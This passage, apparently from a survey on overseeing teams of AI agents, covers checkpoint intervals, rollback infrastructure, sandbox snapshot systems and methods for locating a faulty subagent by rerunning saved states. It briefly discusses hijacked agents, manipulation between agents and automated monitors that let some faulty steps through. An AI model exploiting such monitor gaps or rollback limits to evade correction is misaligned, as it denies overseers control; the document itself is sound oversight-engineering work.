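Some outside actions should stay in force after a restore. For example, if an agent goes back only to compare another supplier, its existing approval for the purchase may still be valid. Zheng and colleagues' checker therefore treats past authorisations as permanent, and a restored agent has to work with them.

In the school laptop example, the school approves the purchase once, the agent may pay only one supplier, and shipment must follow payment. The agent reserves the budget, saves a checkpoint and receives the approval. It chooses supplier R, and the trusted software that controls its tools authorises the payment. The agent then restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L.

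The restored workspace dates from before the approval. If the software relied on the workspace alone, it might ask the school for the same approval again, or let the agent pay L after it had authorised payment to R. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a record that the agent cannot change. Let *d*(*x*) be the action that a tool call *x* refers to, and let *D* be the set of actions already authorised. The software applies two rules:

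- If *d*(*x*) is not in *D*, the call needs a new authorisation. The software grants it only if the purchasing rules allow it, and then adds *d*(*x*) to *D*.
- If *d*(*x*) is in *D*, the call reuses the existing authorisation, and *D* does not change.

The restored approval call refers to the same action as the original, so the second rule applies. The agent moves past the approval step without sending the school a new request. If the software refused the call because the approval already existed, the agent would be stuck, since payment has to follow approval.

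Payment to L is a different action, so it falls under the first rule. Write *r* for the budget reservation, *a* for the approval, *p*ᴸ and *p*ᴿ for payment to each supplier, and *s* for shipment. The rules allow two complete sequences:

*r a p*ᴸ *s* and *r a p*ᴿ *s*

After the software authorises payment to R, the record contains *r a p*ᴿ. The software then blocks payment to L, because adding *p*ᴸ would produce a sequence that does not match the beginning of either permitted sequence. For the same reason, the timing of a fork matters. The agent may fork into one branch for each supplier right after the approval, because either branch could still finish. After payment to R, the branch for L no longer could.

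The software treats an authorisation as final even if it has not yet sent the payment request. Restoring the run after authorisation but before payment therefore can't lead to a second payment.

This approach depends on knowing which calls refer to the same action, which their wording may not show. Two calls to "approve purchase 42" could be the original and its restored copy, or two separate requests. Zheng and colleagues prove that a checker without the links between calls, actions and authorisations cannot always give the right answer, even with a complete list of all three. *ACRFence* does not need these links registered in advance, but it infers them from the content of the calls and can get them wrong.

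The checker also catches plans that are safe separately but not together. Suppose a company's normal release procedure requires approval before deployment, while its emergency procedure allows deployment first and a report afterwards. An agent that deploys first can no longer follow the normal procedure, but if the software prevents it from deploying first, it can't use the emergency procedure. The checker therefore rejects a workflow that requires both procedures to remain possible.

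The Lean proofs cover a finite version of the model. They establish that:

- the checker accepts a change exactly when a safe way to continue exists;
- it handles all six forms of fork, restore and merge in the model correctly;
- the software switches to the new rules in one step, even if a tool call arrives at the same time;
- later tool calls preserve the safety conditions.

Pen-and-paper proofs show that the checker needs the links between calls and authorisations, and that the full system behaves like an ideal one that makes each change in a single step. The extension to tasks whose steps are only partially ordered is also done with pen and paper.

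In tests, the checker took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds to accept a change, which is negligible compared with a model call. The time can grow very quickly when many steps can happen in any order. The guarantees hold only if every call has the correct action attached. If an operator registers two different purchases as the same action, the second can reuse the first one's approval.

### Rollback infrastructure

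The harness can ask for a refund or a cancellation, but another organisation usually has to carry it out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes rollback infrastructure for this purpose, including mechanisms for voiding or undoing agents' actions and standard ways for people and organisations to request this. Parts of it already exist. For example, banks can void fraudulent transactions, and social media companies can take down posts.

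The proposal covers more than honest mistakes. If someone hijacks an agent, its user could ask to have the resulting actions undone. If harmful text spreads from one agent to another, the operator of their communication channel could withdraw the messages before more agents read them. Two parties could also agree in advance to reverse a deal if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. In the running example, a mail service that supported reversal might withdraw B's email if the partner had not yet opened it.

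The organisations that would have to provide rollbacks may not want to. An online shop would find it harder to predict demand if agents' orders were often reversed, and someone would have to check each request. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene if the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and compare this with the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Demand for rollbacks could be high. *Safe to Resume?* cites a 2026 business survey in which 79% of respondents had reversed an agent's action. The survey was commissioned by Kore.ai, a company that sells AI agents.

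Chan and colleagues also warn that easy rollbacks could lead developers to put less work into oversight and users to monitor their agents less, because the rollback system's operator would bear much of the cost of a mistake. One possible answer is to offer rollbacks through insurance, with users paying premiums or a share of the cost. Another is to make access depend on how reliable the agent has been. Some actions, such as a robot injuring someone, can't be rolled back, so the harm has to be prevented or compensated instead.

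## How often to save, and what it costs

An overseer can return an agent only to a moment that the harness saved. Saving more often leaves less sound work to repeat after a fault, but each save takes time and storage. Operators of large computers have weighed this tradeoff since the 1970s. Their rule for how often to save is a good starting point for agents, but it leaves out what is often the largest loss from an agent's mistake.

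### The Young–Daly rule

Let *C* be the time that one save holds up the work, *T* the interval between saves, and *M* the mean time between faults. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the run. A fault strikes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys *T*/2 of work, and this happens once in every *M*. The total share of time lost is therefore about

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*).

Lengthening the interval shrinks the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero, that is, where −*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0. This gives

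*T* = √(2*CM*).

At this interval the two terms are equal, and together they come to √(2*C*/*M*).

In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young derived the rule for ordinary business and engineering jobs. At the installation in his example, a save took 15 seconds and failures were 14.72 hours apart on average, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. He meant the rule to cover operator errors, programming errors and bad data as well as hardware failures.

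If saving a team of agents takes 20 seconds and a fault occurs every 50 hours on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 20 × 180,000) ≈ 2,683 seconds, or about 45 minutes. The loss is then about 1.5% of running time.

| Interval | Lost to saving | Lost to repeated work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.67% | 0.08% | 6.75% |
| 15 minutes | 2.22% | 0.25% | 2.47% |
| 45 minutes | 0.74% | 0.75% | 1.49% |
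| 1 hour | 0.56% | 1.00% | 1.56% |
| 2 hours | 0.28% | 2.00% | 2.28% |
| 4 hours | 0.14% | 4.00% | 4.14% |

The exact interval matters little. Saving half or twice as often as the rule recommends raises the loss by only a quarter. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the estimate of *M*, so an estimate four times too high only doubles the interval. This is useful because operators can rarely do more than guess how often agents go seriously wrong.

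The rule rests on several assumptions:

- Faults strike at random, and the interval is much shorter than the time between them.
- Every save takes equally long, and work stops while it happens.
- After a fault, everything returns to the latest checkpoint.
- Somebody or something notices the fault at once.

The first assumption is not very strict. According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), the average loss is *T*/2 whatever the distribution of the faults. Young noted, however, that failures cluster in practice because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. An agent that returns to the same misleading file could also fail in clusters.

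Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, refined the rule for machines that fail often, allowing for failures during a restart and for several failures in one interval. The refined version is

*T* = √(2*CM*) [1 + ⅓√(*C*/2*M*) + (1/9)(*C*/2*M*)] − *C*

as long as *C* is less than 2*M*. Its running time is within 0.2% of the best possible. For the team above it shortens the interval by 13 seconds. It makes more difference when saves are slow and faults frequent: with five-minute saves and a failure every 15 minutes, Young's rule gives 12.2 minutes and Daly's 9.1. The time needed to restart does not appear in the formula, because the run pays it once per fault whatever the interval.

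### Applying the rule to a team

More agents make more mistakes. If each agent makes a serious mistake once every 50 hours on average, a team of five makes one every 10 hours. If the overseer returns the whole team to the last save each time, the best interval between saves falls to 20 minutes and the loss rises to 3.3%. A team of a thousand makes a serious mistake every three minutes, for which the rule gives an interval of 85 seconds and a loss of 47%. The approximation is unreliable at a loss that high, but the result is enough to rule out returning everyone each time.

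Selective rollback redoes only the tasks affected by a failure. This avoids most of that loss but breaks the assumption that everything returns to the latest checkpoint. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) makes this point and leaves open whether the rule is accurate for such systems.

As a rough correction, if a rollback discards on average a share *f* of the team's work since the checkpoint, the second term becomes *fT*/(2*M*) and the best interval becomes √(2*CM*/*f*). For the team of five, if each rollback discards one agent's work, *f* is 1/5 and the interval returns to 45 minutes.

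A deadline can justify saving more often than this. Benoit, Perotin and colleagues (2021), in *Checkpointing Workflows à la Young/Daly Is Not Good Enough*, point out that the more tasks run at once, the more likely it is that one will be severely delayed. If the orchestrator needs every subagent's result before it can continue, that one delay holds up the whole team.

### When nobody notices the fault

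The rule assumes that somebody or something notices a fault at once, which is true of a crash but not of a wrong unit conversion. Let *L* be the average detection delay. After a mistake, an agent loses the work from the last sound checkpoint to the fault, which is *T*/2 on average, and also everything from the fault to its discovery. The lost share becomes

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *L*/*M*.

With a two-hour detection delay, the new term is 2/50, or 4%, and the total rises from 1.5% to 5.5%. Even if saves took no time and happened continuously, the run would recover only the 1.5%. Detecting faults after one hour instead of two would recover 2%. An overseer with limited resources would therefore gain more here from faster detection than from more frequent checkpoints.

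Supercomputer researchers faced the same problem with silent data corruption, where a flipped bit changes a number without stopping the program. In *When is multi-version checkpointing needed?*, Lu, Zheng and Chien (2013) modelled errors that go unnoticed for some time and derived an interval of about √(2*C*(*M* + *L*)). This seems plausible, since faults waste more work the longer they go unnoticed.

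But Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) proved the formula wrong in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. The best interval is still about √(2*CM*), because the delay adds the same loss to every fault however often the program saves. Differentiating the expression above gives the same answer, since *L*/*M* does not contain *T*. Their proof is exact when both the times between errors and the delays follow exponential distributions. For other distributions, the result is a good approximation if the delay is short compared with *M*.

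Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, instead recommend an interval slightly longer than the delay in detecting a fault whenever that delay exceeds the usual best interval. However, their formula rounds the delay down to a whole number of intervals, so it counts no loss from a delay just shorter than one interval. The work done between the fault and its discovery is still useless in that case, so Aupy and colleagues' answer is more convincing.

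### How many checkpoints to keep

Detection delay has a larger effect on how many checkpoints the harness must keep. If a fault goes unnoticed for a time *L*, the harness can save up to ⌈*L*/*T*⌉ checkpoints in the meantime (the brackets mean rounding up), and all of them contain the fault. It needs one more from before the fault, so it must keep at least

⌈*L*/*T*⌉ + 1

checkpoints. With a two-hour delay and saves every 45 minutes, ⌈2.67⌉ + 1 is 4.

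Four checkpoints are enough only if the delay never exceeds two hours. If two hours is the average of an exponential distribution, some delays will be much longer. Aupy and colleagues show that the chance of a fault outlasting all *k* stored checkpoints is at most e^(−(*k* − 1)*T*/*L*). For four checkpoints, this bound is about 32%. Bringing it below 1% takes fourteen checkpoints, reaching back ten and a half hours. Lu, Zheng and Chien found that the large machines they studied might need from two to more than a dozen checkpoints to cover errors acceptably.

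Faster saves can raise the risk of losing every good checkpoint. Aupy and colleagues modelled a machine that keeps three checkpoints and has an error every 8.76 hours, which is detected about 18 minutes later on average. When each save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every good checkpoint during ten days of work was 1 in 2,617. When saving and restoring were ten times faster, the best interval fell below 35 minutes and the chance rose to about one half, because the three checkpoints covered less than two hours instead of five.

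The same could happen to an agent harness that saves after every turn but keeps a fixed number of checkpoints. If turns take about three seconds, the last hundred checkpoints cover only five minutes. Aupy and colleagues suggest future research on keeping some older checkpoints instead of only the most recent ones. For example, a harness could keep every checkpoint from the last hour, one per hour from the last day, and one per day before that. The overseer might then have to go back somewhat further than necessary, but would rarely have to start from the beginning.

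### Crab: saving only when something has changed

Saxena and colleagues include in *C* only the "exposed" part of a save, which is the time the program spends waiting. On a large machine, a full save may take minutes in the background but hold up the computation for only seconds.

Crab, the system from Wu and colleagues whose recovery tests appear above, saves in the background while the agent waits for the model, as Planarian does. It also skips turns that leave nothing to save. Reading the agent's commands is a poor way to identify such turns. Shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls in Wu and colleagues' recordings, and a command that runs a script looks the same whether the script prints a number or starts a server. Crab therefore observes what happens in the operating system, using three components:

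- The **inspector** records which files have changed, which programs have started or ended, and which running programs have written to memory. It compares the sandbox with its state at the last checkpoint, so it can ignore a short-lived program that has already ended.
- The **coordinator** passes requests from the agent to the model. A new request means that the agent has finished its turn, so the coordinator forwards it, asks the inspector what has changed, and orders a save of the files, the programs, both or neither. It holds back the model's response until the save is complete.
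- The **host engine** carries out the saves for all sandboxes on one machine. It gives priority to any save that is already keeping an agent waiting, and makes a checkpoint available only when all its parts are complete.

Over 75% of turns changed nothing worth saving. The share ranged from 70% to 87% across three combinations of agent and benchmark, and at the upper end Crab cut checkpoint traffic by 87%. On 2,063 turns that the researchers labelled by hand, the inspector never missed a change. It triggered some unnecessary file saves, but these add little overhead.

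With one crash in every task, Crab's running times stayed within 1.9% of runs without crashes or checkpoints. Runs with a full save at every turn were up to 3.78 times slower, but the slowdown depended heavily on how many sandboxes shared a machine. The table gives task times in seconds for Claude Code on Terminal-Bench.

| Sandboxes on the machine | No crash, no saves | Crab | Full save every turn | Restart from the beginning |
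|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 107 | 108 | 107 | 160 |
| 32 | 106 | 108 | 146 | 166 |
| 64 | 111 | 111 | 340 | 169 |
| 96 | 126 | 127 | 476 | 201 |

With 16 sandboxes, full saves added no measurable time. With 64 or more, saving was slower than restarting after the crash, because the sandboxes competed for the same disks. On a second benchmark, where agents mainly edited code and left few programs running, full saves added almost no time even with 96 sandboxes. An overseer running five agents on a large machine can therefore probably save everything at every turn, whereas a company hosting thousands of sandboxes needs something like Crab.

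Most of the difference in save time comes from memory. File snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds, even when many ran at once, because the file system only has to record which blocks belong to the old version. A process dump takes longer because it writes a program's memory to disk. Dumps took 1.3 seconds when 16 programs of 128 MB each were saved at once, and 47 seconds with 64 programs of 1 GB each. For comparison, the median turn in these recordings lasted 3.34 seconds.

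All these timings come from replays of recorded tasks the agents had solved, so they measure the load on the machine, not changes in the agents' behaviour. The tasks were also short, about two minutes each for Claude Code. An agent that keeps a large database in memory for days would take longer to save.

### DeltaBox: saving only the difference

Crab reduces the number of saves, while DeltaBox makes each one smaller. Dong and colleagues found that one step of a coding agent's search changed an average of 12.2% of its program memory and about 0.005% of its files, so copying everything each time mostly duplicates data that hasn't changed.

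DeltaBox keeps files in layers. To save, it freezes the layer the agent has been writing to and puts an empty one on top. If the agent then edits an old file, the change goes into the new layer and the frozen version stays intact. To restore, DeltaBox switches back to the old set of layers.

To save running programs, DeltaBox makes a paused clone of the agent's process. The clone shares the original's memory, and DeltaBox copies a piece of memory only when one of them changes it. To restore the saved state, DeltaBox makes a new clone from the paused one. It also writes the memory to disk in the background in case the paused clone is no longer available.

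Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with two sandbox systems that save whole virtual machines. The agents searched for code repairs by trying many alternatives, with about 26 saves and 28 restores in each search.

| System | Average save | Average restore | Running time, relative to model calls and actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | 1.64 to 1.86 times |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms | 1.74 to 2.04 times |
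| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms | 1.01 to 1.02 times |

DeltaBox also saves while the agent is waiting for the model, so saving caused no measurable delay. When the paused clone was missing, restoring from disk took 9.29 milliseconds.

These speeds matter most for agents that go back dozens of times in a search. If an overseer restores one subagent a day, the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds is irrelevant. Faster saves are more useful to an overseer because they make it practical to save a checkpoint just before every doubtful action.

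DeltaBox's quick restore works only if the agent's process has no other threads or child programs running at the time. Other agents have to use the copy on disk. DeltaBox also covers only the agent's process and a designated set of files. Alternative branches share the rest of the virtual machine, so a change outside that set affects all of them.

### Storage and secrets

Paused clones use memory, and without any limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. To control this, Dong and colleagues can skip saves after commands that only read, limit the number of paused clones, and delete checkpoints that the search can no longer return to. The last method suits an automated search, which has a definite list of states it may revisit, but an overseer may need to return to any checkpoint, because it might turn out to be the last one before a mistake.

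Memory dumps take up the most space. If each agent saves fourteen 1 GB dumps, five agents need 70 GB and a thousand need 14 TB. The conversation takes up very little space by comparison. A harness could therefore keep every version of the conversation, most versions of the files and only a few memory dumps, provided it records which conversation, file and memory versions belong together.

Inspect, from UK AISI, lets one sandbox snapshot transfer at most 4 GiB of data by default. If a snapshot exceeds the limit, that checkpoint fails. Inspect usually saves only changes, so the untransferred data accumulates and later checkpoints can keep failing too. The limit applies to each transfer, not to total storage, so an operator has to watch both.

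A checkpoint also copies any passwords, access keys or personal data in the directories it covers. If an agent deletes a key from its sandbox, the key remains in earlier checkpoints. Inspect's usual method encrypts the backups, but its alternative writes a complete, unencrypted compressed archive each time. A memory dump can be riskier, because it may include a decrypted key that a program never writes to a file.

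Keeping checkpoints for longer gives the overseer more time to notice a mistake, but also gives an intruder more to steal. Access keys that expire within hours reduce that risk, although the harness then has to supply a fresh key after a restore.

### Tokens

Restoring an agent's conversation also means the model has to process it again. If C's context at 6:00 held 150,000 tokens and the server's cache no longer contains them, the first call after the restore has to process all 150,000. Later calls can reuse the result. This extra processing happens once and is usually small compared with the hours of model calls that C then repeats.

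If an agent sends its full history with each call, the total number of input tokens grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose each of *n* steps adds *b* tokens. The run then uses *b*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *bn*(*n* + 1)/2 input tokens. If each step needs only the previous result, sending just that result uses about *bn*.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared full histories with shorter prompts for GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 linked mathematics problems. Sending the full history used 35,124 input tokens per chain, while sending only what the next step needed and checking each answer used 3,217. The shorter prompts solved all 70 chains, compared with 67 for the full history, though the answer checks may explain the improvement. Caching reduces the savings from shorter prompts. On an artificial chain of 64 steps, the full history took 7.1 times as much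 input, but only 1.72 times as much after adjusting for cached text.

Resuming from a plan saved as a short list of verified results takes fewer tokens than resuming from a long transcript. But the list leaves out everything the agent knew and didn't record, so it suits problems with clear intermediate answers better than open-ended research.

Checkpoints can also save tokens, because several attempts that share a beginning can all start from one saved state. When Wu and colleagues tested this for training agents, forking from a saved state used 40% to 64% fewer tokens than repeating the shared part. They also examined a run in which an agent spent 17 of its 52 steps, and half of its tokens, cleaning up after its own mistakes. They estimate that restoring checkpoints instead would have cut the run from 434 seconds to 307, but they calculated this by editing the recorded timeline rather than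 running the agent again.

### The price of checking

Detection delay was the largest loss in the worked example. The overseer can reduce it by checking the work more often, but each check also takes time. Aupy and colleagues analyse this tradeoff by assuming that the system detects errors only when it runs a check. A checkpoint saved immediately after a successful check is known to be sound, so the system never has to go back further than that.

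How often to save and check depends on which takes longer. When checks are quick, a system should run several between checkpoints. When saving is much faster than checking, it should save several times between checks and, after finding an error, test the stored checkpoints to locate the last good one. In one example, with 6-second saves and 100-second checks, checking at every third checkpoint was best. Agents are an extreme case of the second situation, since a save can take milliseconds while a person may need many minutes to understand what a subagent has done.

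Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for how often to check for errors. Let *V* be the time one check takes. An error wastes the whole interval instead of half of it, because nobody discovers it before the next check. The share of time lost is therefore about *V*/*T* + *T*/*M*, and the best interval *T* is about √(*VM*), without Young's factor of 2.

They tested the exact version of this rule on 16-step arithmetic chains, in which GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, 51 of 100 chains succeeded. They counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, and the rule correctly predicted which of the tested intervals would need the fewest calls in total: 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively. The checker was a program that could not make mistakes, an advantage few overseers have.

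No study seems to have measured how long a person needs to review a subagent's work. If a team had a fault every 50 hours (3,000 minutes) and its agents waited ten minutes for each review, the rule would give an interval of √(10 × 3,000) ≈ 173 minutes and a loss of about 11.5%. This loss is nearly eight times the loss from saving and crash recovery. Letting the agents continue during the review reduces their idle time, but the review still takes ten minutes of the reviewer's time.

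An automated monitor is quicker but misses some faults. If it accepts 20% of wrong steps and rejects 10% of right ones, Zhao and colleagues' formula implies that one check multiplies the odds of error among accepted steps by 0.2/0.9. An error rate of 4.9% then falls to about 1.1%. A second check would bring it to about 0.25% if the two checks fail independently, which is doubtful when the same model does both. Some faults will therefore end up in checkpoints marked as sound, so a harness should keep a few checkpoints from before the latest successful check.

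## Finding the faulty subagent and redirecting it

So far, the overseer in the running example has known that C adopted a wrong conversion at 6:10. In practice, at 8:00 the overseer might know only that B's figures look twice as high as they should. C may have sent B a bad table, B may have misread a good one, or the orchestrator may have asked for the wrong thing. A saved history lets the overseer find the cause by experiment. The overseer reads the history, guesses where the fault began, forks the run before that point, changes one message, plan or setting, and compares the fork's result with the original's.

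### Editing a message in a saved run

AGDebugger, a tool from Microsoft Research, supports this procedure for teams of agents that communicate by messages. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing five developers. The developers diagnosed failed runs by reading one long text file, and they had to rerun the whole task to test a fix.

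AGDebugger saves the state of every agent before the team processes each new message. A user can scroll back to an earlier message, rewrite it and save the edit. The tool then does three things:

1. It loads the checkpoint from just before that message into every agent.
2. It opens a new session, which shares the earlier history with the old one, and keeps the old session.
3. It puts the edited message back in the queue, and the team continues from there when the user resumes.

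An overview shows each session as a column, so the user can see where two continuations diverge. Rolling back returns every agent to the chosen point, so in the running example A would lose its sound work too.

Restoration is deliberately approximate. Each type of agent needs its own functions for saving and loading state, and its developer decides what they cover. For the agent that browses the web, a checkpoint holds the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of scripts running on the page or of the remote website. Epperson and colleagues call this policy "good enough" because the agent will look at the page again before it continues. The policy suits browsing better than work with files, where the agent may look again and find results of steps it took after the checkpoint.

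In the first part of the study, six people each diagnosed two failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of an orchestrator, two agents that write and run code, one that reads files and one that browses the web. One task asked for a baseball player's statistics from 1977, and the other for the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The logs held 71 and 90 messages, or about 6,400 and 7,200 words. People spent about ten of their fifteen minutes reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors about as well with a reduced version of the tool that couldn't rewind the run, although five of the six preferred to be able to rewind.

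Reading everything is not feasible for the longest runs. The first Fermat run produced 6 billion output tokens, which one person would need about twelve years of nonstop reading to finish at 700 words a minute, roughly the pace of these sessions.

In the second part, eight other people received a list of the errors and had half an hour to steer one of the two runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table and report the first row. Five shortened an instruction, and five changed the plan. The participants rated resetting 4.9 out of 5, the highest score of the three main features, but only two got the right answer. Both had edited messages near the start of the run.

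Two successes are too few to establish that early edits work better, but they plausibly could. Late in a run, the context holds dozens of messages that reflect the old plan, and the model may follow those instead of the edited one. After several failed edits, one participant resorted to writing a demand in capital letters. For C, the risk from leftover messages favours a checkpoint from before the first mention of the wrong conversion, even if a later message looks easier to fix.

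Other edits failed because the participants didn't know how the agents worked. Some told the browsing agent to visit three websites, but it could do only one task per instruction. Nobody changed an agent's settings, apparently for fear of breaking it.

### Naming the agent and the step

In failure attribution, a person or a model uses the log of a failed run to identify the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the target as the decisive error, which is the earliest action whose correction would turn the failure into a success if later actions could adjust to it.

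Their benchmark, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures. With the models of early 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the faulty agent and 14.2% for identifying the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models reached step accuracy of up to 52% on the benchmark's short logs, which average 9 steps, and 39% on its longer ones, which average 29. The best model named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. The long-log results appear to rest on only 28 logs, and the study did not test the newest models.

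An overseer choosing a checkpoint needs to know which agent caused the fault, but not the exact step. Any checkpoint from before the fault is suitable, and the only drawback of choosing an earlier one is repeating more work.

A more basic objection is that many failures have no single culprit. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 of the benchmark's failures and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. (Zhang and colleagues' own annotators had been unsure of 15% to 30% of theirs.) There were three reasons, and some cases had more than one:

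- In nine cases, the team had made several attempts with different plans, each with a mistake of its own.
- In five, the fault lay between two agents. For instance, an orchestrator told the browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, there was no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so low scores on this benchmark partly reflect doubtful labels. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also states that several agent-step pairs can meet the definition of a decisive error.

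The definition is open to dispute. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest one after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose the failure in the running example is that the partner receives wrong figures. Correcting C's choice of conversion at 6:10 would have prevented this, so that choice is a decisive error and C is at fault under the first definition. But B could still have checked the table at 7:14, so failure became inevitable only when B sent the email at 7:15, which puts B at fault under the second definition.

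### Measuring where a run went wrong

Labels are unnecessary if the agent can continue many times from each saved state. Let *V*(*t*) be the probability that the agent succeeds when it continues from its state after step *t*. The loss at that step is

Δ(*t*) = *V*(*t* − 1) − *V*(*t*).

In a failed run, these losses add up to the chance of success the agent had at the start, so each step has a measurable share of the failure. A negative loss marks a partial recovery.

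Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimated these probabilities for 47 failed runs by a single coding agent, using about 331 reruns for each failure. In 17 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was spread over many steps. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through a run, usually while the agent was only reading. In one run, a file search that led the agent to the wrong part of the program reduced the number of successful reruns from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32.

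Four reviewer models marked the first mistake in each log. At 66% of the steps they marked, the agent's chance of success did not fall. Sixteen reruns on each side of a step can miss a small drop, but a second agent gave nearly the same figure, 63%. Models that read a log tend to mark either an early slip that did no harm or the step where a wrong idea becomes visible, which may be well after the agent adopted it.

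When a run deteriorates gradually, the overseer would do better to look for the latest checkpoint from which the work can still succeed than for the subagent at fault. Shen and colleagues found a point of no return in all 47 runs, but even their full procedure would rarely locate the largest drop exactly.

### DoVer: testing a guess with an edit

DoVer treats a diagnosis as a guess and tests it. Ma and colleagues adapted AGDebugger so that software could do what its human users did, in four steps:

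1. A model splits the log into attempts, with a new one starting wherever the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, a model names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
3. A model turns the guess into an edit, either to the orchestrator's plan or to an instruction it sent to a subagent.
4. The system restores the checkpoint at that step, applies the edit and lets the team continue. It does this three times.

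A guess counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. If fewer than two succeed but the agents carried out the edit at least twice, the guess is partly confirmed if they got more than 20% further with the task, and refuted otherwise. All other results are inconclusive, usually because the agents did not follow the edit.

| Tasks | Edited attempts | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
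|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

DoVer repaired 18% to 28% of edited attempts with one team of agents and 49% with another. It confirmed or refuted about 30% to 60% of the guesses. A failed task often had three or four attempts, so the repair rates don't show what share of tasks were repaired.

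Refuting a guess is useful because it keeps the overseer from investigating the wrong fault. In one case, the suspected fault was that the browsing agent had not found a file, so the edit told it to open that file. The agent did, but the task still failed because the agent had already opened the file in the original run. A failed rerun doesn't always rule out the suspected fault, though, since the edit may have been badly worded or a second fault may have remained.

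Inconclusive results can reveal what the agents lack. One edit told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll a page at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom and improved its handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three previously inconclusive cases.

The success rates probably overstate how well DoVer would work for an overseer. The model that wrote the edits had the correct answer to each task, which an overseer seldom has, although an overseer who knows that a conversion is wrong has nearly as much to go on. The agents and the debugger also ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer models have long since overtaken. Ma and colleagues do not appear to have rerun the same checkpoints without edits, so some of the repairs may be due to luck.

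### Rerunning the unedited checkpoint

Luck has a large effect on these results. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs by teams of agents three times each, with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 runs had at least one failed repeat. By the same reasoning, a failed run can also succeed when it is repeated with nothing changed.

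Suppose the overseer corrects an instruction to C and reruns the checkpoint ten times with the correction and ten times without it. Four of the edited reruns produce good tables, as do three of the unchanged ones. The estimated benefit is therefore 10 percentage points, not the 40 suggested by comparing the edited reruns with the failed original run. Even the 10-point benefit is doubtful. Seven successes can't split evenly between two groups, so if the edit did nothing, the edited group would still come out ahead half of the time.

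| Edited reruns that succeeded | Unedited reruns that succeeded | Chance of so large an advantage if the edit does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 50% |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4% |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 1% |

Ten reruns of each kind are enough to detect an edit that nearly always works. The overseer would need about 350 of each to reliably distinguish a true success rate of 40% from a true rate of 30%.

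*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) turns this comparison into a benchmark. Small agents did office work for a simulated online shop, and the researchers collected 62 failures that tended to recur. For each failure, a model read the log, chose a step and proposed one replacement action. The agent then continued five times from the new action and five times from the original one. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

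In one of these failures, an agent processed a customer's refunds for late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. The table lists four of the proposed repairs.

| Proposed change | Successes with the change | Successes without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a fuller email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
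| Change a refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changing the refund spoiled a run that had a fair chance of recovering by itself. Without the unedited reruns for comparison, the change would have looked merely useless. But five reruns are few, and a result of 3 against 0 would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Across all 62 failures, unedited reruns from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time. The best of 13 models scored +51.3, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

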